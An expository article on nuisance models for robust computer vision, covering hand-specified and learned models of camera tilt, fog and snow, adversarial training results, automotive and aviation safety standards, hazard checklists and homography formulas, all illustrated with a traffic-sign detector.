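# Hand-specified and learned models of nuisance variation for robust vision

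## What a nuisance model is and what it is used for

Robust computer vision is the study of how to keep a vision system accurate when the viewing conditions change but the object in view does not. For example, a camera might photograph a 60 speed-limit sign at noon in clear air, then with the camera tilted ten degrees, then in fog, then in falling snow. A driver would read 60 every time, but a computer receives four grids of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel and colour, and the grids have little in common. The tilt moves every edge, the fog pulls the black digits and the white background towards the same grey, and the snow adds white specks over both.

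An engineer who wants the answer 60 in all four cases needs a nuisance model, which describes how tilt, fog and snow change a picture in terms precise enough for a computer to apply. People can write one down from geometry and physics, or fit one to example photographs.

A classifier is a neural network that gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as "speed limit 60". A detector finds objects in an image, such as the signs in a street scene, then draws a box around each one and labels it. Both learn from labelled examples. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right label, computes a number for how wrong the output was (the training loss), and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the loss. A generative network outputs an image instead of a label. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the images a network learned from and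 the images it meets later, such as when a classifier trained on summer photographs is used in winter.

### From a nuisance to a function

Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, counted any geometric distortion, occlusion, lighting change or other deformation as a nuisance if it doesn't change the image's true label. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, defined a nuisance for a task y statistically, as a variable n that affects the image but contains no information about y (their mutual information is zero). They also proved that, when the labels are discrete, the image can always be written as x = f(y, n), where f is a fixed function and n is a nuisance independent of y, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find f.

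The two definitions can disagree. If, in a set of photographs, the signs warning of ice appear mostly in snowy scenes, snow carries information about the label. By the statistical definition it is then no longer a nuisance, although removing the snow would not change what any sign means. The looser definition is more useful for engineering: a nuisance factor is something that changes an image without changing the right answer. The right answer still depends on the task. If the camera tilts, a classifier should still label a 60 sign as 60, but a detector's box has to move with the sign.

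Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, turned the factor into a function. A nuisance model G(x, δ) takes an image x and a setting δ, the nuisance parameter, and returns the image as it would look under that setting. The nuisance space Δ is the set of settings the model may use. For tilt, δ is one angle and Δ might run from −10 to +10 degrees. For snow, δ might hold several numbers that govern how thick the snowfall is and which way it blows. Everything the model can make from one photograph is then the set

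B(x) = {G(x, δ) : δ ∈ Δ}.

The images that a nuisance model can produce from one original form a low-dimensional set. A colour image 32 pixels square consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A tilt model varies only the angle, so it traces a single curve through that space. The weather and lighting models shown by Robey and colleagues have eight numbers in δ, so each traces a surface of at most eight dimensions. A model cannot produce images that lie off its curve or surface.

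The choice of Δ matters as much as the choice of G. Robey and colleagues give rotation as an example, with δ ranging over the full circle. On European roads, a blue disc with an arrow pointing up orders drivers to go straight ahead, but the same disc rotated by 90 degrees orders them to turn. Rotation is therefore a sound nuisance model for this sign if Δ is limited to ten degrees, but not if it extends to ninety.

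### The norm-bounded model and why snow does not fit it

Much of the research on robustness concerns adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered very slightly in order to make a network fail. The usual setting lets the attacker add a pattern δ to the image, subject to a bound on its size:

G(x, δ) = x + δ, with Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

As Robey and colleagues point out, this is also a nuisance model. It is hand-specified, since people chose both the operation and the bound. In the most common version, the bound applies to each pixel separately, so no brightness value may change by more than ε. A standard bound is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The attacks in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) illustrate how small this change is on LPIPS, a measure that compares how a neural network responds to two pictures.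 The images altered within this bound lay at an average distance of 0.067 from the originals, slightly less than the 0.074 that resulted from trimming two pixels off an image and resizing it.

A snowflake that lands on one of the black digits changes a pixel's brightness from perhaps 40 to perhaps 240. That is a change of 200 steps, twenty-five times the budget. Raising ε enough to allow this change would also allow changes that erase the label. Already at 128 steps, the set around every image includes a plain mid-grey rectangle. The same rectangle is then an allowed version of both the 60 sign and the 80 sign, and no classifier can be right about both.

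Any snowy photograph can be written as the clear one plus some difference. But a bound on the size of that difference treats all differences of a given size alike, while snow accounts for only a tiny, highly structured subset of them. Tilt poses the same problem, since shifting a sharp edge by even one pixel can turn black pixels white.

Training against norm-bounded attacks can make a classifier much more robust to image defects that such attacks cannot produce, provided the bound is small enough to leave accuracy on clean images mostly intact. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on copies with 15 synthetic defects such as blur, noise, snow and fog. Ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy on the damaged images. Adversarial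 training gave 73.8% at the standard bound of 8/255 and 82.7% at 1/255. For fog and loss of contrast, however, every method they compared did worse than ordinary training. The earlier *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reported a starker difference: under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 55% and the ordinary one 85%.

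### Writing the model down or learning it

A hand-specified model is a nuisance model whose form people write down using geometry, physics or simple image operations. Tilt is a simple example, because it only requires multiplying pixel coordinates by a rotation matrix. Robey and colleagues give another, which fits in five lines of code. It changes the background colour behind a handwritten digit by replacing every pixel whose brightness is 12 or less with the chosen red, green and blue values.

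They saw no such formula for weather, and argued that G has to be learned from images. A learned model is a nuisance model whose form comes from fitting it to examples, usually with a generative network. Their version needs a set of clear images and a set of snowy images, which need not show the same scenes. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) reached a similar view from work on adversarial robustness. They wrote that many real changes are "virtually impossible to write down" as equations. They trained a generator g on pairs of images, one an altered version of the other, and defined the allowed set as {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}. The norm bound now limits a short internal code z, which the generator turns into a plausible change of the whole picture.

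Analytic models of weather in images exist, and in Robey and colleagues' experiments a network learned to imitate them. Yet the stronger of their two arguments that snow must be learned is that no such model exists, a claim Robey (2024) repeated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Their snowy traffic signs come from *CURE-TSR* (2017), which used Adobe After Effects, a video-effects program, to add the snow. Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) published the recipe for the parent dataset in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*: a filter casts a white glow over the frame, then a snowfall generator adds 10,000 to 140,000 drops. The other main source of snow and fog was ImageNet-C, a test set from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), and its weather is also generated by algorithms.

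The network still recovered enough of the effect to be useful, even though it was trained only on images, without the procedure that generated the snow. The weaker claim, that deriving a realistic snowy image from physics is extremely hard, also still holds. But data without real snow cannot show whether a learned model gets closer to real snow.

The difference between hand-specified and learned models is one of degree. A fog formula is hand-specified, but someone can fit its density to photographs. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a synthetic dataset of German traffic signs, mixes the two kinds much more thoroughly. Its makers fade the sign colours by a rule, with random amounts that follow the fading of real signs, and add wear and dirt with a generative network trained on just over 200 worn signs. Rendering software then supplies the lighting, and further processing adds camera flaws.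 In practice, a model is hand-specified if people chose its operations and their order, even when some of its numbers come from data.

### Training, testing and proving

Training is the most common use. Engineers pass images through G, keep the original labels and add the results to what the network learns from. Robey and colleagues write the aim as

min over w of E [ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) ],

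where w stands for the weights, y for the right label, ℓ for the training loss and E for the average over the training images. In words: for each image find the setting that hurts most, then choose the weights that do best on average against those worst settings. Cheaper schemes draw δ at random.

To test a trained network, engineers run it on G(x, δ) for many settings of δ and count the errors. ImageNet-C does this with 15 effects at five strengths each. Fawzi and Frossard searched the nuisance space for regions where a classifier fails, which is more informative than an average error rate. Such tests are useful in safety-critical work because engineers don't have to wait for a rare blizzard to learn how a braking system behaves in one.

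A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a network's answer is right for every δ in Δ, including the infinitely many settings that a finite test leaves out. Wong and Kolter obtained certificates over a learned model of lighting. A certificate covers only the images that G makes. If G renders snow badly, the certificate is still valid for those images, but it does not guarantee correct answers on real snow.

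A nuisance model needs to be more realistic for testing than for training. The result at 1/255 suggests that training can help even when the images are unrealistic, since accuracy rose even though the altered images looked nothing like fog or blur. In a test, however, the error rate on unconvincing simulated snow is weak evidence of the error rate on real snow.

### How a nuisance model fails

A nuisance model's coverage is how much of the variation encountered in use it can produce. Kireev and colleagues found a failure of coverage when they trained a network on images that all had random noise of the same strength. The network's loss was lowest near that strength and higher for weaker noise, which should be easier. It had learned to handle one noise strength, but in use it would encounter a range. Leaving half the training images clean and retuning the noise strength raised accuracy on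 corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%.

Wong and Kolter measure how well a nuisance model covers real variation. They take a clear image and a real altered version of it, then find how close the model can get to the altered version using any setting in Δ. A large gap means that the model misses that case. A small gap is weaker evidence, because a norm-bounded set with a huge ε leaves no gap even though it also contains unrealistic images, such as a plain grey rectangle.

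Fidelity is how closely the model's images match real images of the same condition. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, added fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear-day driving photographs and had three AI models judge the results. The judges accepted 3.3% of the snow images made with Albumentations, a widely used library of hand-specified effects, compared with 91.7% of photographs of real snow. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately and no people checked their judgments, but noisy judging does not explain a gap this wide.

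Label preservation means that the correct answer stays the same after the change, and learned models have the worse record on it. With a second hand-specified library, imgaug, 97.5% of rejections were for unrealistic appearance alone. With the image generators from OpenAI and Alibaba, 74.0% and 66.7% of rejections were for altered scene content alone. The judges seldom rejected these generators' images, so those rejections amount to roughly one in ten of all judgements for OpenAI's and one in thirty for Alibaba's. On a traffic sign, even a small alteration can change the correct label. The generator in *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) sometimes distorted the digits of a speed limit or left one out. If a 120 sign loses a digit but keeps the label 120, the network is trained on a wrong label.

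The hand-specified libraries can preserve content perfectly, as Ruck and colleagues say they do, only while the effect is mild. In the dataset of Temel and colleagues, the highest severity is designed to make small and distant signs nearly impossible to see. The labels stay the same even though the images no longer contain the information needed to identify those signs.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human recognition to decide where Δ should stop. They showed altered pictures to about 2,000 participants and looked for the point at which recognition began to suffer. For frost, that point came at a visual change of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that a vision system should still work on pictures changed up to that point. They set the limit on the visible change in the picture and not on δ, because the same increase in brightness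 can improve a dark photograph and spoil a bright one.

Coverage describes a single model. Unmodelled variation is the variation met in use that none of a project's models produces. For example, a team might have good models of tilt, fog and falling snow, but none that puts settled snow on a sign. If wet snow then sticks to the sign and hides the 6, the team could sample every setting of its models and never produce that image.

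## Listing the conditions a vision system must handle and their ranges

Engineers building a vision system, such as one that detects roadside signs in images from a car's front camera, need a list of the nuisance factors it will meet and a range for each before they choose how to model them. Without the list, they won't build a model for a condition they haven't thought of. The list starts from the operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system has to work.

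### Stating the operating domain

For self-driving cars, the common vocabulary comes from ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, particles in the air, lighting, data connection) and moving things such as traffic. Anyone who specifies a system's operating domain must give an objective measurement for each condition, for example rain below 2.5 mm per hour for a system that copes only with light rain. A broad entry includes every narrower condition under it, so engineers who list only "snowfall" are claiming that the detector works in a blizzard.

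An engineer working through these headings would soon find sun glare, fog and falling snow. Snow on the sign is easier to miss, because the standard leaves each project to define sign quality. A tilted camera and a dirty lens are conditions internal to the vehicle, which the standard covers only in a non-binding annex.

A car may meet conditions that its makers did not design for. Suppose they designed for visibility down to 100 metres, but weather records for a mountain road show 50 metres on some mornings. On those mornings the car has to detect the fog and then stop or hand over to a driver. ISO 34503 calls for a measurable boundary and a fallback manoeuvre because, in practice, no written domain will cover everything a car meets.

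Aviation has a similar scheme with an extra level. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) machine-learning guidance separates the operating domain of the whole system from a more detailed one for the part that contains the trained network. The two domains can also differ for the sign detector. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for Britain's standards body BSI, describes a filter that rejects frames that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and can put the car into a safe state. If such a filter also rejects frames from a badly soiled lens, the network only has to handle dirt up to the level at which the filter starts rejecting frames.

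### What the standards ask of the data

A sign detector can fail even when all its hardware works, for instance when low sun washes out a stop sign. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of this kind. Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, describes the standard's central question as whether the specified function is safe enough.

ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether the developers know of them and whether the car behaves safely in them. Developers test the known unsafe scenarios, then improve the system or narrow its domain until the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to search for unknown unsafe scenarios through long road trials or random combinations of conditions in simulation. Wet snow stuck to a sign is an unknown scenario until somebody sees it happen, and it may remain unmodelled even after a team lists it.

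ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adds requirements on the data used for AI in production cars. According to Hawkins, developers must look for dataset gaps that could lead the network to violate a safety requirement, and specify a countermeasure for them. They must also report any part of the input space where the system falls short. In its summary of the specification, the software company Ansys lists representativeness, completeness and fidelity among the data properties to consider, and synthetic test cases among the suggested test methods.

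The BSI example shows that even a large collection of photographs can be too small to meet these demands. Its detector has to find stop signs in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of one. The data must represent every viable combination of four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. There are 1,728 combinations, including some that cannot occur, such as sun glare in the dark. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, while one image of each kind in every combination would take 74,304. Photographs taken on ordinary drives will also mostly show ordinary weather.

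Hawkins fills the gaps with synthetic images, using a simple mathematical model for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. People check random samples of the generated images. Hawkins also uses synthetic changes to create rare combinations of conditions for the final test, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light.

The fog scale is the weak point. The requirement lists fog as "none, low, med, high", but the test shows that the detector stays accurate enough up to a haze setting of 0.5. Without a conversion between the two scales, nobody can tell whether 0.5 covers "high" fog or only "low". The example is deliberately simplified, but a real project would have the same problem unless it measured fog in a physical unit from the start.

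EASA uses the network's domain to guide how training data are chosen, collected and prepared, and later to monitor the data in operation. In its guidance, it also expects applicants to show that the data represent the domain and that verification covers it. None of this is binding yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026, but that its responses were still outstanding in September. A newer issue of the guidance, published in June, extends it to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

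### Hazard checklists

The headings of a domain standard describe conditions in the world. An engineer still has to work out how each condition degrades an image, and a checklist helps with this. Safety engineers have long examined complex systems with a method called HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis). They go through the system part by part, combine each quantity with guide words such as "more", "less" or "none", and ask what could go wrong in each case.

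*CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, applies the HAZOP method to computer vision. It considers the light sources, the medium between object and camera, the objects, the camera and the algorithm, and applies words such as "more" and "less" to the properties of each. For example, "more" particles in the medium suggests fog or falling snow, and "less" transparency of the camera's lens suggests dirt. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts spent a year writing a list of more than 900 entries. The list had grown to over 1,000 entries by 2023, according to Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*.

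There is some evidence that the entries pick out real difficulties. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) adapted the list to stereo vision, which computes distance from two cameras, and applied it to five datasets. Nine stereo algorithms run on the same images tended to do worse on frames that contained a listed hazard. The paper also listed test cases that no existing dataset covered. These results are good support for using the checklist to plan data, but stereo matching is a different task from reading signs, and the comparison could not reveal a hazard missing from both the list and the datasets.

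In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) extended the method to lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and found that lidar shares many risk factors with cameras. Adding another sensor therefore does not necessarily shorten the list of conditions.

Hu and colleagues derived nuisance models from a checklist of 1,470 hazards. They first dropped entries that a change to a single image cannot represent, such as hazards in the algorithm or in timing, which left 954. They then checked 50 ready-made image effects against those entries. Forty-five matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. To keep their experiments manageable, they kept one effect per entry and ended with eight, including frost, blur and brightness but not fog or falling snow. A team that started from the ready-made effects instead of the checklist might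 never notice the hazards that no such effect represents.

### Setting a range by what people can see

A checklist entry comes without a range. Weather records and mounting tolerances can show what a camera will face, but not the point at which the right answer stops being recoverable from the picture. Hu and colleagues , who took that limit from human recognition, measured how much an effect changes an image x into x′ as

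Δᵥ = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is a standard score of picture quality, equal to 1 when nothing is lost. They set Δᵥ to zero if the change was invisible or improved the picture.

Participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose "car" or "not car". The experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each effect and collected five answers per image. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers sorted the pairs by amount of visual change, smoothed the results and looked for the point where accuracy fell significantly below that on the originals. They set a second limit where answers on the altered images began to differ from answers on the originals, whether or not those answers were correct. Engineers can check a network against the second limit without labelled images.

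On ordinary photographs, accuracy began to fall at a visual change of 0.48 for random colour shifts, 0.77 for contrast and 0.98 for blur from poor focus. The curves hardly changed when the researchers recomputed them from random subsets of the photographs, so the limits seem to hold for new pictures of the same kind. They do not carry over to a different kind of picture, since the limit for frost dropped from 0.84 on the photographs to 0.61 on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures.

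None of the 13 classifiers tested met the limits with 95% confidence. The requirement is strict because it allows no loss of accuracy, and some shortfalls were tiny. ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.5% to 99.1% under random noise. But on CIFAR-10 images, one network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

The choice of range also changed which network ranked best. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small images, one network ranked first of seven under JPEG compression, but it came fifth when Hu and colleagues tested it across the whole range in which people still recognised cars. ImageNet-C, the counterpart for larger images, goes beyond the limit of human recognition for brightness but stops short of it for frost, noise and blur.

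Applying this to the sign detector requires new experiments and some caution. People had to recognise cars in these tests, but reading a speed limit depends on much smaller details. Drivers can also look at an approaching sign for longer than a fifth of a second, so a limit based on such brief glances may be too lenient on the detector.

The quality score suits effects that weaken the picture or add noise to it. It doesn't suit camera tilt, which lowers the score even though the sign stays readable. It also doesn't suit snow on a sign. A lump that hides a digit on a speed limit sign changes very little of a full street scene, so the score barely changes even though nobody could read the limit. It makes more sense to set the range for tilt in degrees, and the range for snow by asking people whether they can still read the sign.

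A visual change of 0.84 also does not correspond to any particular weather. Engineers need matching clear and foggy photographs, or a fog model, to find the visual change that fog with 100 metres of visibility causes. An unrealistic model will put the limit in the wrong place. If the operating domain extends past the human limit, the car has to slow down or use other information, because a wider nuisance space would not preserve labels.

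### Six factors for a sign detector

An engineer's options for handling each condition depend on whether a formula for it exists, what information about the scene the formula requires, whether the condition's range has a physical unit, and which example images are obtainable. Example images can be paired, showing the same scene with and without the condition, or unpaired, showing different scenes.

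Camera tilt is the easiest case. If the camera turns about the centre of its lens, the angle and the focal length determine where every point moves in the image, whatever its distance from the camera. The range in degrees depends on the mounting tolerances and how much the car pitches under braking. Turning a camera on a tripod produces pairs of images at different tilts.

The effect of dirt on the lens doesn't depend on distance. The dirt appears out of focus at a fixed place in the frame, where it blocks some light from the scene and scatters other light into the picture, so it glows when sunlight hits the lens. A simple formula can describe both effects, but someone has to supply the pattern of the dirt. The range describes how much of the lens the dirt covers and what fraction of light passes through it. Photographs taken before and after wiping the lens make good pairs of dirty and clean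 images.

The date, time and place determine the sun's position, and the range for sun glare is given as the sun's angle from the direction the camera points. Hawkins uses 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The spread of glare across the image depends on the lens and on how the sensor handles very bright light. When the sun is just outside the frame, blocking it with a board gives a nearly perfect pair of images with and without glare, but this doesn't work when the sun is directly behind the sign.

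Visibility in metres is a good measure of fog. Meteorologists commonly define it as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5%, and a well-known formula gives the contrast that remains at other distances. In fog with 200 metres of visibility, a sign 80 metres away keeps about 30% of its contrast and a sign 20 metres away about 74%. Applying the formula to a photograph therefore requires the distance to everything in view, which a single photograph doesn't record and which has to come from a second sensor or an estimate. Unpaired photographs of fog are easy to collect, and driving the same route again in clear weather gives approximate pairs.

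Snowfall is measured in millimetres of melted water per hour, but the same rate can produce different images because flake size, wind, exposure time and the speed of the car all change the length and density of the streaks. A physical model can describe each flake, but it needs many unknown inputs. A parked camera can provide pairs of images of a road sign that differ mainly in the snow, because the flakes move between frames while the sign stays still.

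Snow on the sign is the hardest condition to specify. Where it sticks depends on wind, temperature and the shape of the sign, and no standard formula describes this. The share of the sign it covers is easy to measure but doesn't predict difficulty well, since 10% coverage is harmless along the border but not over the first digit. Photographs are scarce, although a crew could slowly collect pairs by photographing snowy signs, brushing them clean and photographing them again.

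How long a condition lasts also matters. Falling snow may hide a sign in one frame and reveal it in the next, but snow stuck to the sign hides the same digit in every frame as the car passes. A detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame, and always finds the other nineteen, can still succeed on 95% of frames. A requirement based on pooled frames therefore also needs a limit for each sign. The list should also include combinations of conditions, because falling snow, snow on signs and a dirty lens tend to occur on the same day. Even a careful list will be incomplete, and only data from real driving can give a statistical estimate of what it misses.

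| Factor | Is there a formula? | Scene information it needs | Range and unit | Paired images | Unpaired images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera tilt | Yes, exact for rotation about the lens centre | None beyond the focal length | Degrees, from mounting tolerance and vehicle motion | Easy: turn the camera | Easy |
| Sun glare | Partly: the sun's position is exact, the spread of light depends on the lens | Sun direction, lens and sensor properties | Degrees between sun and camera direction, plus brightness | Possible if a board can block the sun | Easy on sunny days |
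| Fog | Yes | Distance to every point, colour of the fog | Visibility in metres | Approximate, from repeated drives | Easy where fog is common |
| Falling snow | Only flake by flake | Distance, lighting, flake size, wind, car speed, exposure time | Millimetres of melted water per hour, which does not fix the appearance | Near pairs from a parked camera | Easy in winter |
| Snow on the sign | No standard one | Outline of the sign, position of its symbols | Share of the sign covered, a poor guide to legibility | Possible: brush the sign clean | Scarce |
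| Dirt on the lens | Yes, once someone supplies the dirt pattern | Light falling on the lens, no distances | Share of the lens covered and light passing through, in percent | Easy: wipe the lens | Easy |

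## Writing changes of geometry and brightness by hand

Camera tilt has the most complete formula of the six factors on the sign detector's list. Other simple changes have formulas that are just as short, and each one either moves pixels or changes their values.

### Formulas for single images

Measure each pixel's position (u, v) from the centre of the image. Rotating the image by an angle θ, scaling it by a factor s and shifting it by a pixels across and b pixels down moves that pixel to

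u′ = s(u cos θ − v sin θ) + a
v′ = s(u sin θ + v cos θ) + b.

The nuisance parameter δ consists of the four numbers θ, s, a and b. The new positions rarely fall on the pixel grid, so for each pixel of the new image, software computes where that point lay in the original and takes a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels.

Some of those points lay outside the original image and had to be filled in. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, filled the empty corners either with black or with a mirror image of the border. Classifiers trained with one filling did significantly worse on images with the other. Choosing a filling at random for each training image largely solved the problem.

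For brightness and contrast, a common formula for the value x of one pixel is

x′ = c(x − m) + m + b,

where m is the average value over the image, c stretches or shrinks the contrast and b brightens or darkens. Software clips any result below 0 or above 255, which destroys information. If a white sign and the bright sky behind it both end up at 255, no later step can separate them.

This formula is only a rough model of a camera. A longer exposure multiplies the light that reaches the sensor, and the camera compresses the values before storing them, roughly by raising them to the power 1/2.2. Doubling the exposure therefore multiplies the stored values by about 1.37. To simulate exposure changes realistically, an engineer can undo the compression, multiply, and compress again.

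Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

x′(u, v) = Σ k(i, j) x(u − i, v − j),

where the weights k add up to 1. Equal weights over a disc imitate poor focus, and equal weights along a short line imitate motion. One set of weights for the whole picture assumes that everything in it blurs equally. That is often wrong for poor focus, because near and far objects blur by different amounts.

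### Turning the camera and moving it

The rotation formula applies when a camera rolls about its viewing direction. When a car brakes, its camera pitches instead, which moves points near the edge of the picture farther than points at the centre. A different formula gives these movements exactly.

Let P be the position of a point in the scene, measured from the camera, and Z its distance ahead. The camera records the point at the pixel p = (u, v, 1), where Zp = KP. The 3 × 3 matrix K holds the focal length and the position of the image centre. If the camera turns about the centre of its lens, a rotation matrix R gives the point's new position, P′ = RP. Substituting P = Z K⁻¹p gives

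Z′p′ = Z K R K⁻¹ p.

Dividing the three numbers on the right by the last of them gives the new pixel position. The unknown distance Z multiplies all three, so it cancels. The matrix K R K⁻¹, known as a homography, therefore moves every pixel to the right place without any information about the scene. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the camera pitches down by 2 degrees, a point at the centre moves up by 35 pixels and a point 500 pixels above it moves up by 44.

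If the camera also moves by t, then P′ = RP + t, and the new pixel position is proportional to

K R K⁻¹ p + K t / Z.

Distance no longer cancels when the same camera moves sideways. If it moves half a metre to the right, a sign 20 metres away shifts left by 25 pixels, while a building 100 metres away shifts by only 5. This difference, called parallax, uncovers a strip of the building up to 20 pixels wide that the sign used to hide. Even an engineer who knows every distance can't fill that strip from the first photograph, because the camera never recorded it.

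A flat object is an exception. All its points satisfy nᵀP = d, where n is the direction the surface faces and d its distance from the camera. That makes it possible to replace t by t nᵀP/d, and the movement becomes a homography again:

K (R + t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

Road signs are flat, so this formula can reproduce how a cropped sign looks from any position in front of it. That covers all changes of viewpoint for a classifier that receives only the crop. A detector takes the whole street scene as input, and the formula is correct only for the sign, not for the pole, the trees and the parked cars.

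A car pitches about a point some distance from the lens, so its camera moves as well as turning. If that point is 1.5 metres behind the camera, a pitch of 2 degrees moves the camera vertically by about 5 centimetres. This shifts the image of a sign 20 metres away by a further 2.6 pixels, an error most projects can probably ignore. Lens distortion bends straight lines, and software has to correct it before applying the homography.

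### Searching for the worst setting

Rotation and shift together have only three parameters, few enough to try a grid of settings. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image. Their grid had 775 settings, combining 31 angles with 5 shifts along each axis, and they counted an image as correct only if the classifier classified it correctly at every setting. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

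| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, random setting | CIFAR-10, worst on grid | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, random setting | ImageNet, worst on grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random settings | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

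The standard CIFAR-10 classifier has mediocre accuracy on randomly rotated images, but a grid search over rotations and shifts shows that for nearly every image, some small rotation and shift makes it fail. Training on random settings fixed much of this weakness on CIFAR-10 but almost none of it on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random settings worked much better but took about six times as much computation.

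Gradient search, the usual tool for finding adversarial examples, did worse than random guessing on rotations and shifts. It computes which small change in the angle or shift raises the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats. After 200 steps it had lowered the standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only to 62.7%, while the worst of ten random guesses lowered it to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks, and gradient search gets stuck on the nearest one. The angles that fool a classifier can also fall in separate ranges, so a correct answer at 5 degrees and at 15 degrees doesn't guarantee one at 10.

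A grid might miss failures between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reported that checking 7,500 settings lowered accuracy only slightly further. This suggests that the grid missed few failures, but only a certificate can guarantee that there are no others. Grids also quickly become impractical as parameters are added. With ten values per parameter, three parameters need a thousand runs of the network per image and eight need a hundred million.

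Networks are still sensitive to orientation, although they have improved enormously since these experiments. DINOv2 is a widely used vision network that learned from a very large set of unlabelled images. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a simple classifier on top of it marked which pixels belonged to which object, with an overlap score of 0.762 out of 1. The score fell to 0.456 when the images were given a quarter-turn. CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, are also a popular starting point. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that they coped better than other networks with six of ten visual factors, including colour and texture, but worse with unusual poses and partly visible objects. A team starting from a large pretrained network therefore still has to run the grid. These results don't predict the error of a sign detector at 5 degrees, because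 a quarter-turn is a much bigger change than a loose camera mount would cause.

### Ranges that change the right answer

A network learns wrong answers when a correct formula is applied over too wide a range. The rotation example from Robey and colleagues covers the full circle of angles, including the half-turn that makes a handwritten 6 into a 9. Suppose the two digits are equally common and a half-turn swaps them exactly. Training on all angles then pairs each shape equally often with the labels 6 and 9. The network minimizes its loss by giving each label a probability of 50%, even when the digit is upright. Training on the worst angle leads to the same result.

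Viewpoint has a similar limit. The homography can produce an image of a sign viewed almost edge-on, squeezed into so few columns of pixels that nobody could read it. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined nine large vision networks for unstable viewpoints, where a small camera movement greatly changes the network's internal description. For one painting, two of CLIP's unstable viewpoints hid the picture's structure.

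Sometimes the safe range differs from class to class. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied random cropping, which cuts out part of a training image and enlarges it. They trained ResNet50 on ImageNet many times, allowing smaller and smaller crops, down to 8% of the picture. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The harm carried over when they reused the network to recognise species in a different dataset, where accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%.

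They also proved a theorem about the cause. If a change alters the right answer for some images but the training labels stay the same, a network that fits its training data perfectly must be wrong on those images. The theorem can't be the whole explanation, because they found similar losses in some classes with weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't change the images.

Part of the reported harm came from the test labels. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with corrected labels that allow several right answers per image. The average drop in accuracy over the 50 worst-hit classes shrank from 5 points to 1. For "barn spider", the strongest cropping now gave the highest accuracy. But 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, and some of the confusions were between unrelated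 things such as bath towels and pillows.

Their explanation for the remaining losses also applies to training on signs. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but still be labelled "car". The network then answers "car" when shown a wheel, so accuracy on the class "wheel" falls although nothing is wrong with that class's own training images. Similarly, a crop of a 120 sign can lose the 1 and cause the network to classify 20 signs as 120.

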